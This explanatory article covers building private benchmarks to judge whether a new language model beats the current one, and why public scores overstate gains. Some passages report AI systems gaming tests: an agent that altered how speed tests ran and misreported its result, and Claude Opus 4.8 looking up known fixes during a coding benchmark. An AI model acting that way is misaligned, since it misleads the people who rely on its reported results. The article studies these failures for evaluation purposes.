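# Private benchmarks for judging whether a new language model is better at your own task

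## What a benchmark score says and what a private benchmark is for

A private benchmark is a set of unpublished test questions that a person or team assembles to compare language models on one particular job. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which take in text and produce text. Developers release new versions every few weeks, usually with scores on public benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. Someone who already relies on a model for a narrow purpose, such as reading invoices or sorting complaints, often can't tell from these scores whether to switch to a new one.

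### From a question to a score

Some benchmarks are simple. AIME 2025, which comes from an American school mathematics competition, has 30 questions. One asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 97 is divisible by 17, and the file stores the answer, 70, with the question. The programmer Simon Willison ran this set on his own laptop in August 2025. A script sent each question to the model eight times, and a rule compared the final number in each reply with the stored answer. The score is the share of the 240 replies that were correct.

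A *case* is one test input together with whatever is needed to score the answer, which in that example is the number 70. A *run* is one fresh attempt by a model at one case. The *checker* is the fixed rule or program that marks the answer without using a language model, and the *pass rate* is the share of runs it marks as right. When no fixed rule can mark the answer, as with an essay, some benchmarks use a second large language model (LLM), called an *LLM judge*.

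Practitioners' terms vary. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a case a task and a run a trial, and many people call the whole exercise an "eval". Willison, who released a small tool for such tests in July 2026, wrote that working out the vocabulary took him longer than any other part of the project.

### What the score belongs to

It is tempting to read a score as a property of the model, like the weight of a car. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide to the charts in release announcements, treats it instead as the output of a function with four inputs:

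score = f(model, settings, harness, scoring rule)

The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and the reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. The *harness*, which many writers call the "scaffold", is everything around the model in the test: the prompt, the tools, the retries, and the code that extracts the final answer from the reply. Settings are technically part of the harness, but it helps to list them separately because they are so easy to change. The scoring rule determines which answers count as correct.

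How much the test setup affects a score depends on the task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared four programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Each program used a different prompt, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch tried various prompts and temperatures on one open model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce with so few questions. The setup matters more on harder tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where the model has to fix real software over many steps, Epoch found that switching the harness alone changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

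CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, supplied a more extreme case in December 2025. Its maintainers had tested Claude Opus 4.5 in their own harness, CORE-Agent, and reported 42%. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who also built a benchmark out of his own everyday programming requests, told them that the model did far better inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They tried it and got 78%. The older Claude Opus 4.1 went the other way, as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports:

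| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

A user of Opus 4.1 would have kept it based on the left-hand column but switched to Opus 4.5 based on the right-hand one. The right-hand column is stronger evidence. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives one run of 45 tasks for each of these four results, so the older model's nine-point lead is only four tasks and may be luck. The newer model's 36-point lead is 16 tasks, which is unlikely to be luck. The maintainers did not know why the harness mattered so much for Opus 4.5, but one of their guesses was that the newer Claude models are better tuned to Claude Code.

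The maintainers then checked the marking. The rule had rejected some answers over tiny rounding differences, and a few tasks allowed a valid reading that nobody had foreseen. After the maintainers re-marked eight tasks by hand and dropped one that nobody could reproduce any longer, the same model's score rose from 78% to 95%.

The scoring rule can also change how models rank. Snorkel AI publishes a coding leaderboard that counts solved checkpoints in three ways, labelled strict, iso and core. Among its top four rows, GPT-6 Astra leads by three checkpoints out of 196 on the strict count, GPT-5.6 Sol by one on the iso count, and Opus 5.5 by six on the core count. Each row names the harness and effort level as well as the model, which is useful because GPT-6 Astra appears twice, at $3.87 per checkpoint on very high effort and $1.33 on medium.

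For models that write and run programs, even the computer matters. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six allocations of computing resources. The most generous allocation scored 6 percentage points above the tightest. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of under 3 points on such benchmarks unless the set-ups are documented and match. A job that only reads an email and returns a few values has much less to fear from a shortage of memory, but its prompt, its settings and its marking still differ from those behind any published score. (Scores can also come out too high because a model met the questions in training, which is a separate problem.)

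### Three meanings of "better"

Composite indexes try to measure which model is the most capable in general. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for example, merges many benchmarks into one scale, using each model's highest score on each benchmark across effort levels and providers. Using the highest score makes sense for tracking the upper end of what models can do, but it is a poor guide for a user who runs the model on medium effort to save money.

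The answer also depends on what the index includes. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* ranked Gemini 4 Argon first on 6 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 second and GPT-6 Astra third. GDPx, a 206-task benchmark released in November, leaves out government and real estate because its makers wanted to cover the fields where frontier models will have the most impact. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall and, in the same headline, called it bad at software engineering.

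A software company would care more about that weakness than about the top place. It needs to know which model is best at its own work, and public benchmarks help only as far as their questions resemble that work. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, told McConnon in *AI's new benchmark rule* that "Performing well on a benchmark is just that—performing well on that benchmark." The blogger ezyang (2025) made a similar point about the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose headline coding benchmarks came from programming contests, teaching exercises and bug fixes. Those cover a small part of what people ask of a model, even within programming.

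Anyone who already has a model in place needs to know whether the new one, the *candidate model*, beats the *current model* at this job by enough to justify a switch. Even the best model in the world for the job may not be worth the trouble of switching if the current one fails only once in 500 runs. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents (models that carry out several steps with tools) and found that prompts and workflows become tailored to one model's behavior. A newer model can break them, so some teams keep old models running beside the new ones. Consistent with this, Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on the monitoring company's customer data, found that teams test new releases quickly but retire old models slowly.

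Published scores are least useful for choosing between models that score almost the same. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with tiny differences in their headline scores. According to Lambert in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, those differences didn't help in deciding which of the two to use.

A private benchmark can show which model is best at the owner's job and whether a candidate beats the current model there, but not how capable a model is in general. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) distinguishes "frontier evals", which the company's researchers use to measure models across many fields, from "contextual evals", which fit one workflow in one organisation. OpenAI had plenty of frontier evals but found that it still had to build contextual evals for its own internal tools.

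### An example: supplier emails

Suppose a small manufacturer uses a language model to turn suppliers' emails into order records with five fields: order number, item code, quantity, unit price and delivery date. A supplier writes that it can send 120 bolts, item code FB-08, for order 4471 at €0.42 each, arriving on 14 March instead of 7 March. The record should give 14 March as the delivery date. If the model enters 7 March, the record will look fine, but the bolts will arrive a week later than the manufacturer expects and production will be delayed.

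To build the benchmark, someone who handles these orders writes 40 cases by hand, each with an email and its correct record. These are the *seeds*. The team uses a template, a program or a language model to derive four *generated cases* from each seed, and a person reviews each one before it counts. The 160 generated cases bring the total to 200. The current model and the candidate each attempt every case five times in the harness the company uses, for 1,000 runs per model. The checker compares the five fields with the correct record, and in the simplest version a run passes only if all five match.

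If the current model then passes 930 of its 1,000 runs and the candidate passes 950, their pass rates are 93% and 95%. This compares the two models on work the company needs done, using the same prompt, settings and marking. A statistical test is needed to judge whether the two-point gap could be due to chance, and it has to account for the 1,000 runs covering only 200 different emails.

The nearest public equivalent is probably a test in the Decision Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. In this test, models extract facts from 1,500 résumés, receipts, invoices and research papers and make decisions about them. The manufacturer could reasonably use it to shortlist models. But its suppliers may give delivery dates as week numbers or reply in a thread about an earlier order, and a good score on receipts is weak evidence that a model can handle either.

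### Practices that look similar

Some public benchmarks have a secret part. The CORE-Bench maintainers held back a second set of papers, which they planned to use once a model passed 80% on the first. A secret set makes it harder for a model to do well through familiarity with the questions. But it still tests whether a model can reproduce papers' results, so the manufacturer would learn no more about how well a model handles its emails from the secret papers than from the published ones. A private benchmark is useful to its owner primarily because the cases come from the owner's job.

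A private benchmark resembles a suite of regression tests, which programmers run after each change to check that nothing has stopped working. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* says the main purpose of evaluating coding agents is similar: to give confidence that a new prompt, tool or model did no harm. Choosing between models differs in two ways. A model may pass a case on one run and fail it on the next, which an ordinary program rarely does. And Anthropic recommends that a regression suite have a pass rate of nearly 100%, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. The manufacturer therefore needs some emails that its current model gets wrong at least part of the time.

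Production monitoring tracks the live system, so it has the advantage of using real emails. But it covers only the model already in use, errors have reached somebody by the time they show up, and incoming emails don't come with correct records to check against. An A/B test compares two models by splitting live traffic between them. According to Anthropic, it takes days or weeks to reach a result, and the manufacturer would have to let the candidate model handle real orders before knowing how good it is.

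The usual way to judge a new model is to try a few prompts and form an impression. This takes ten minutes and sometimes reveals a failure that nobody would have thought to test for. But it is a poor way to compare models, because the tester chooses the prompts on the spot, usually sees only one reply to each, knows which model wrote it, and will try different prompts on the next model.

### How common the practice is

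*The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), a survey of 1,048 people who build with AI, found that informal "vibe" review was the most common way to evaluate a system, and that evaluation was the problem respondents named most often in their technical set-up. Amplify Partners (2026), the investment firm that ran the survey, reports that 87% of respondents use several models together and that 26% run more than one and compare the outputs. That comparison could be anything from a scored test to a quick look at two answers.

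Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams in 2025 and found that 15 had no set of test cases with expected outputs. The other five had built their own, one from scratch with experts supplying the answers and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports that 52.4% of organisations run tests on a fixed set before deployment, but LangChain sells tools for this, and its figure covers any such testing, however slight. Anthropic's *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), announcing a session for product builders in July 2026, states that most teams shipping agents can't tell whether a new model improves their product. It gives no count, and Anthropic has an interest in customers moving to new models quickly. The two figures suggest that between a quarter and a half of teams keep a test set of some kind, but they don't show how many of those teams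 use it to decide about a new model.

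## Public scores that overstate a model's gain

Teams with no test cases of their own have to judge a new model largely by its public scores. If a benchmark score rises from 72% to 80%, it is natural to conclude that the new model is 8 points better at whatever the benchmark tests. That conclusion depends on four assumptions:

1. The questions were new to both models.
2. Both models had the same harness and the same reasoning effort.
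3. The gap is too large to be luck.
4. The developer did not pick the published result from many.

When one of these fails, a score may be too high, but that doesn't necessarily make the gain too large. If familiar questions add 5 points to each model's score, the difference between the scores stays the same. The comparison goes wrong when one score is more inflated than the other:

reported gain = real gain + (inflation of the new score − inflation of the old score) + luck

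Suppose a new model scores 8 points higher than the old one, but inflation accounts for 1 point of the old score and 5 points of the new one. Then, leaving luck aside, only 4 points of the gain are real. Most studies measure inflation in one model at a time, so the few that compare successive versions are especially useful.

### Questions the model has seen before

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where public benchmark questions tend to spread through code repositories, papers and forum posts. If a model has trained on a question and its answer, which is called contamination, it can sometimes reproduce the answer without working it out.

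An early test of the size of this overstatement used GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote to match the old ones in number of steps and size of answer. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. People working under a time limit also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones. Harder questions were therefore unlikely to explain any lower score a model got on the new set.

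Scores fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and almost every Phi and Mistral model scored lower. The leading models of the time hardly dropped. Their training data may have been cleaner, but Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the explanation that strong models had learned to do the arithmetic, whether or not they had also seen the questions. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that didn't drop, and it seemed unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for its largest model alone. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, solved over half of the new problems.

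School arithmetic was already easy for the best models in 2024. The more recent argument is about SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from the history of open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug description and the code from before the fix, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and developers soon reported scores on it at nearly every model launch. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and advised others to stop too.

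OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons that reinforce each other: faulty tasks and models' prior exposure to the original fixes. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved reliably in 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Often the tests required something the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. A model that has seen the original fix can supply that name and pass where an equally skilled model that hasn't seen it will fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, it recalled in its written reasoning which version of Django, a popular web framework, had introduced a parameter that the tests required.

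Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. The best published score had risen by 6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the previous six months. A few dozen memorized fixes would be enough to produce a gain of that size, but the whole rise can't be attributed to these 31 tasks because older models may have solved some of them too.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced original fixes or exact details for some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task when given little more than its ID. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark had appeared in a model's training data. The answers show that the models had memorized material from some tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

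Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure that. They disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering and rewriting code, and rewording the description, but kept the bug and the tests the same. The pass rate fell from 46.8% to 35.6% for GPT-5.4-mini, from 44.6% to 36.2% for GPT 5.1, and from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost 14.4 points, but only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the description caused almost none.

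The disguise might simply have made the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model's pass rate stayed at 17.27%. This suggests that the disguise didn't add difficulty, but the evidence is limited because 17.27% is only 19 tasks, and a drop in the same proportion as before would have been only four or five tasks. Some of the points lost in the earlier drop also reflect useful knowledge instead of memorised answers, since knowing Django's file names helps someone who works on Django. Neither benefits a company whose code has never been public.

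Some models have far more contamination than others. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests four open "base models", which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. It gives each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then lets the model keep writing after it answers. Some models wrote further test questions with the correct answers, and one copied a typo from the original. Marking every question that leaked this way as wrong lowered the average score over 20 benchmarks by 16.6 points for ERNIE-5.5-Flash and 5.0 for MiMo-V2.5, but by only 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 1.3 for Hy3-preview. ERNIE, which had reproduced 80% of the GSM8k test questions, dropped from first place to last.

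The adjustment is harsh, because a model could have solved many of the leaked questions unaided. It also misses any question that a model has seen but doesn't recite. Still, the ranking of these four models depended on how much of the test each had seen.

The same paper compares two successive models from one developer on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules while working that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 task for Kimi K3. In a separate probe, when asked to list the instructions for a task about harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, the newer model included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, which the instructions didn't give. An LLM judge did the counting, and the paper doesn't convert the counts into benchmark points, but they suggest that this benchmark overstates the newer model's ability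 more than the older one's.

### Training on similar tasks

Training a model on tasks similar to a benchmark's questions can raise its score by more than it improves the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Such training is legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves, and it is how models learn most of what they can do. A developer who wants a model to fix bugs, for example, will train it on bug fixes. But a benchmark's questions usually resemble one another more closely than they resemble the rest of the field, because they share a format, a marking rule and often a few standard tricks. A model can learn these and do better on benchmark questions it has never seen, without getting much better at anything else.

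Training on reworded copies of test questions falls between the two kinds of training. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on data that included reworded equivalents of questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. About 4 in every 10,000 training items were equivalents, the rate they estimate for real training data. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions whose equivalents had been left out. In related experiments, training on duplicates of half of a benchmark mostly didn't raise scores on other benchmarks of the same kind. The comparison for MuSR is weak, though, because the main model scored close to chance on the control, a set of detective puzzles, so a real improvement might not have shown up.

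A public score can overstate a model's gain even if no test questions leaked into its training data. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model with different amounts of data from the site. As the share of Arena data in the training mix rose from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data helped little on other tasks.

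The same thing happens with ordinary software. *The benchmarkpocalypse* describes how a programmer had an AI agent spend a month building a text-search engine. The agent's target was a public set of speed tests, and it was told not to tailor the engine to them. It reported that its engine was 1.4 times as fast as a leading one. On other speed tests, the engine was about 10 times slower, and some searches took too long to finish. The 1.4 figure was also wrong, because the agent had changed how the public tests ran. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) observes that the field knows much more about raising scores than about building a meaningful benchmark.

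### Different harnesses and effort levels

A harness can raise a model's score in ways that have little to do with skill. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a test at Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and trains its own model for it. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which also use old bugs from public projects. The standard harness let the models search the web and read each project's history, and both often contained the fix. An AI auditor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the answer in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro.

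Cursor then built a strict harness that removed the project history and blocked the web, apart from the sites that supply standard software packages. These are some of the pass rates on SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Model and effort | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, high | 76.1% | 75.2% |
| Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Opus 4.8, low | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| Opus 4.8, high | 83.1% | 79.3% |
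| Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% |

With both models at maximum effort, Opus 4.8 outscores Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness but only 6.0 in the strict one. About 60% of the reported gain disappears because Opus 4.8 often looked up fixes and Opus 4.6 seldom did. In the strict harness, Opus 4.8 on low effort scores below Opus 4.6 on maximum effort, so a team that upgraded and turned down the effort to save money could get worse results.

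The results were different for the GPT models in the same test. At their highest effort setting, GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points in the strict harness and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4. Because these losses are nearly equal, GPT-5.5 trails GPT-5.4 by about a point in both harnesses.

Cursor has a commercial interest in coding benchmarks, but the largest drop it reports is for its own model, Composer 2.5, which fell from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Pro. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that the maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed the later project history from their tasks. The behaviour may be becoming less common. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

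Developers also count success differently. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* points out that some scores allow a model several attempts at each question and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. With k attempts this measure is called pass@k. If a model has probability p of solving a question on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 60% of the time scores 60% with one attempt (pass@1) and 94% with three (pass@3). Comparing one developer's pass@1 with another's pass@3 would therefore show a large gain even if the two models were identical.

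Readers often can't correct for the overstatement themselves. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all released major models in the first week of September 2026. The published scores for coding with tools put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Fable 5.1. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, doubted that ranking and complained that such results come with very little information about the harness, prompts or tools used.

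### Luck, and picking the best result

A model's score usually varies from run to run and would also change with a different choice of questions, so some leaderboards publish a margin of error. On a visual reasoning benchmark from Scale Labs, Gemini 4 Argon scores 55.4 ± 4.2 and GPT-6 Astra scores 53.6 ± 4.1. The gap of 1.8 points is much smaller than either margin, so it gives little reason to prefer Gemini. GPT-6.1 Sol, at 46.6 ± 3.8, is far enough behind Gemini that the difference is probably not due to luck.

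Singh and colleagues showed how much luck can matter on Chatbot Arena, which rates models by visitors' votes. In March 2025 they entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, each plus or minus about 20 points. Four other models ranked between them.

Luck of this kind is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, but a developer who can see several results and publish only the best tends to publish a score that is too high, even when the models are identical. If the Arena's margins are 95% intervals, the standard deviation of a rating is about 10 points. Under a normal distribution, the best of 10 identical copies would then score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

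Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased Meta models on the Arena in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and also found 10 from Google. The Arena let some developers test many versions privately without having to publish the results. Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclose this. The paper is also inconsistent about how much this testing raises scores in its simulations. In one place it gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

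Versions of a model differ in quality, so choosing the best one is a legitimate way to get a better model. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Aya model, the ratings were 1059 and 1097, and some of that gap may be real. The inflation comes from publishing the same rating that was used to choose the version. A developer could avoid it by collecting new votes for the chosen version and publishing the rating from those votes instead.

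### Gains that hold up on fresh questions

Developers try to keep test questions out of their training data, usually with a filter that removes any text sharing a long enough string of words or characters with a question. This catches many exact copies, but Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of one logic benchmark in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. Its developers had used such a filter and have since fixed the error. Reworded copies are harder to catch, and the best published filter removed only 6.5% of those the researchers had identified. However, the losses of less than 2 points for the DeepSeek and Hy3 base models suggest that a developer can get strong scores with little help from leaked questions.

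Benchmark makers can also hide the questions. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, has a public leaderboard but a private test set. The finance benchmark in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) stayed off the public web until its release. According to the paper, a test no model has seen can become partly contaminated within months.

New questions also need good marking. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro. The next day a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random tasks. The audit found that many tests barely checked the intended feature. To pass one test, a program had to give the wrong answer that 3 is one of the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4.

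OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audits, its leakage checks, and a second score on the tasks that remain after cleaning.

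Some gains clearly do persist on newly written tasks. DeepSWE is a set of 113 coding tasks that its makers wrote from scratch and never added to the public projects. According to Epoch AI, the models work without internet access, and the hand-written checkers accept any solution that behaves correctly. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports scores of 70% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for GPT-5.4, a 14-point gain that neither leaked fixes nor web searches can easily explain. The compared models' scores spanned 70 points, against 30 on SWE-bench Pro, so an older public benchmark can understate the difference between two models as well as overstate it.

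Even DeepSWE's tasks may no longer be new to the models being tested. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares results on 89 of the tasks with results on versions that have slightly different requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changes may have made the tasks somewhat harder, so inflation may not explain the whole drop. Kimi was still ahead on the modified tasks, by 5.5 points instead of 8.0.

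## Real gains that do not reach a narrow task

A model can really improve on fresh, well-graded public questions and still be no better at a particular job. The manufacturer might switch to GPT-5.5 after seeing it score 14 points higher than GPT-5.4 on DeepSWE's new coding tasks, then find as many wrong delivery dates in its order records as before. This can happen in four main ways.

### Where the gain gets lost

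The job may depend on something the benchmark leaves out. Suppose a supplier agrees to deliver in week 12, writes later in the same thread that it will be week 13, and then confirms delivery "as agreed". To get the date right, a model has to work out which message overrides which. Fixing software bugs requires little of this, so a model can get much better at fixing bugs without getting better at finding the right delivery date.

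The current model may also be close to the maximum score. If it passes 990 of its 1,000 runs, even a perfect candidate can gain only one percentage point. Mistakes in the records used as correct answers lower the maximum. If 2 of the 200 records have wrong dates, a model that reads every email properly will score 99%. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores can no longer separate models of different capabilities. The manufacturer would then need to find out whether the job is nearly solved or the test emails are easier than the real ones.

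Sometimes the limit is outside the model. If a supplier writes "same price as last time" but the company's software passes only the latest email to the model, no model can supply the missing price. Similarly, if the prompt doesn't specify whether "delivery date" means the day the goods leave or the day they arrive, a better model still has to guess. One sign of such a problem is that both models fail on the same emails in the same way.

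Finally, a new model may write records differently. It might put "14 March" where the old one put "2026-03-14", add a friendly sentence before the record, or leave the quantity blank whenever it is slightly unclear. If the company's software rejects such records, the pass rate can fall even though the model is better at interpreting the emails. Changing the prompt will often fix this.

### A security company's experience

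Dean Valentine and three friends founded ZeroPath in 2024 to search large codebases for security flaws with language models. When they switched parts of their system from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the company's internal benchmark began to saturate almost immediately. The system made fewer basic mistakes, and its descriptions of flaws and estimates of their severity improved.

The company then tried nearly every major release that promised an improvement. Valentine (2025), in *On Recent AI Model Progress*, reported a small improvement from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called 3.6) and an even smaller one from Claude 3.7. No other model, including OpenAI's new reasoning models, made a significant difference to the internal benchmark or to the developers' ability to find new bugs. Public scores on SWE-bench kept rising during this time. The scanner got much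 better, but Valentine credited ordinary engineering. Most of the other start-up founders he spoke to, in different industries, had had the same experience with new models.

Valentine considered three explanations. The first was that developers were cheating by training on the test questions. They had strong incentives to cheat, and nearly all the benchmarks in their announcements had public test sets. He guessed that this was only part of the truth.

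Another possibility was that benchmarks didn't track usefulness. Most resembled standardised exams, made up of short puzzles that a model could read and solve in a few hundred words. An IQ score helps to predict how well a person will do at work, partly because people don't train for the test, but a model's benchmark score may not predict its usefulness in the same way. To find security flaws in a real application, a model has to navigate more code than it can read at once, work out what the application is supposed to protect, and understand it well enough to see where that protection fails. The public security tests Valentine knew of used isolated blocks of code or web applications of under 1,000 lines.

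His last explanation was that the models were clever enough but didn't do what he wanted. Customers had more security alerts than they could handle, so they wanted to hear only about flaws in live services, preferably ones attackers could reach from the internet. Models given these instructions still reported "potential" problems that nobody could exploit. Valentine suspected that training for conversation had taught them to sound smart, and that speculating about a problem sounds smarter than confirming the code is fine. This is a small nuisance in a chat, but it does more damage in a system where each step relies on the output of the last.

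Valentine's account is decent evidence that one team gained little from several upgrades, but weak evidence about the reason. Valentine gave no scores, so readers can't tell whether a "minor bump" was one point or eight. The account covers a single system, which the company had built around GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a reasoning model might have needed different prompts or a different division of the work. The other founders may have had the same problem. The internal benchmark had also begun to saturate before the disappointing releases arrived. That could explain part of the result, but not why the developers weren't finding more new bugs.

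### What has happened in security since

Models have become much better at security work. In April 2026 ZeroPath published *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (Walker, 2026), a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on 435 C functions with known vulnerabilities, each paired with its corrected version. It reports that the model found the known flaw in 25% to 29% of the pairs, depending on the prompt. All of these flaws had got past human reviewers and into widely used software.

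The model also reported flaws in 37% to 52% of the corrected functions. Some of those may have been real, because fixing one flaw doesn't remove the others, but at that rate over-reporting was probably still a problem. A stricter measure counts a pair only if the model reports a flaw in the vulnerable function and none in the corrected one. GPT-4 scored 12.9% on this measure in a 2024 study. Opus 4.6 scored 13.6% when the prompt only asked for a list of flaws, and 23.2% when it had to justify each flaw at length and a second model checked its answer. The 2024 study asked a simpler yes-or-no question, so the comparison with GPT-4 is rough. Still, a team that upgraded and used the simplest prompt could have concluded that two years of progress had barely helped with this task.

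Larger gains soon followed. Anthropic had models try to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks when Anthropic repeated the experiment. According to Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. The same post cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its harness.

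ZeroPath continues to argue that the harness matters more than the model. Its main example is curl, a data-transfer program built into billions of devices. In *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test*, Walker (2026) points out that a Mythos scan of curl found one minor vulnerability, whereas ZeroPath's harness had earlier helped a researcher get nearly 170 issues fixed. ZeroPath sells this harness, and the comparison favors it. The Mythos scan came after those fixes, so the easier problems were already gone, and "issues" is a broader category than vulnerabilities. But the scan did not find everything that remained. A later release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities that the community effort found after the scan, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Even Walker expects Mythos to bring a substantial improvement in finding flaws.

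The habit Valentine complained about persisted in November 2026, when an Anthropic scanning service sent curl's maintainers 45 claimed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the project's founder, Stenberg, reports that they confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but far too long, and thinks the service labels bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The confirmation rate is low partly because curl decided to set a higher bar for minor vulnerabilities.

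Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) were useful for a team that wants to find bugs, but only 5 (11%) were useful for a team that wants to hear only about vulnerabilities. The same reports would therefore get very different scores on the two teams' private benchmarks.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Coding offers better evidence on what benchmarks leave out. A patch succeeds on SWE-bench Verified if it passes the tests, but a project's maintainers also want readable code that follows its conventions. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by five models as they would any other contribution. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

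METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Because maintainers are inconsistent, METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already accepted. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to adjust for this, and the adjusted rates were still about 24 points below the benchmark scores on average.

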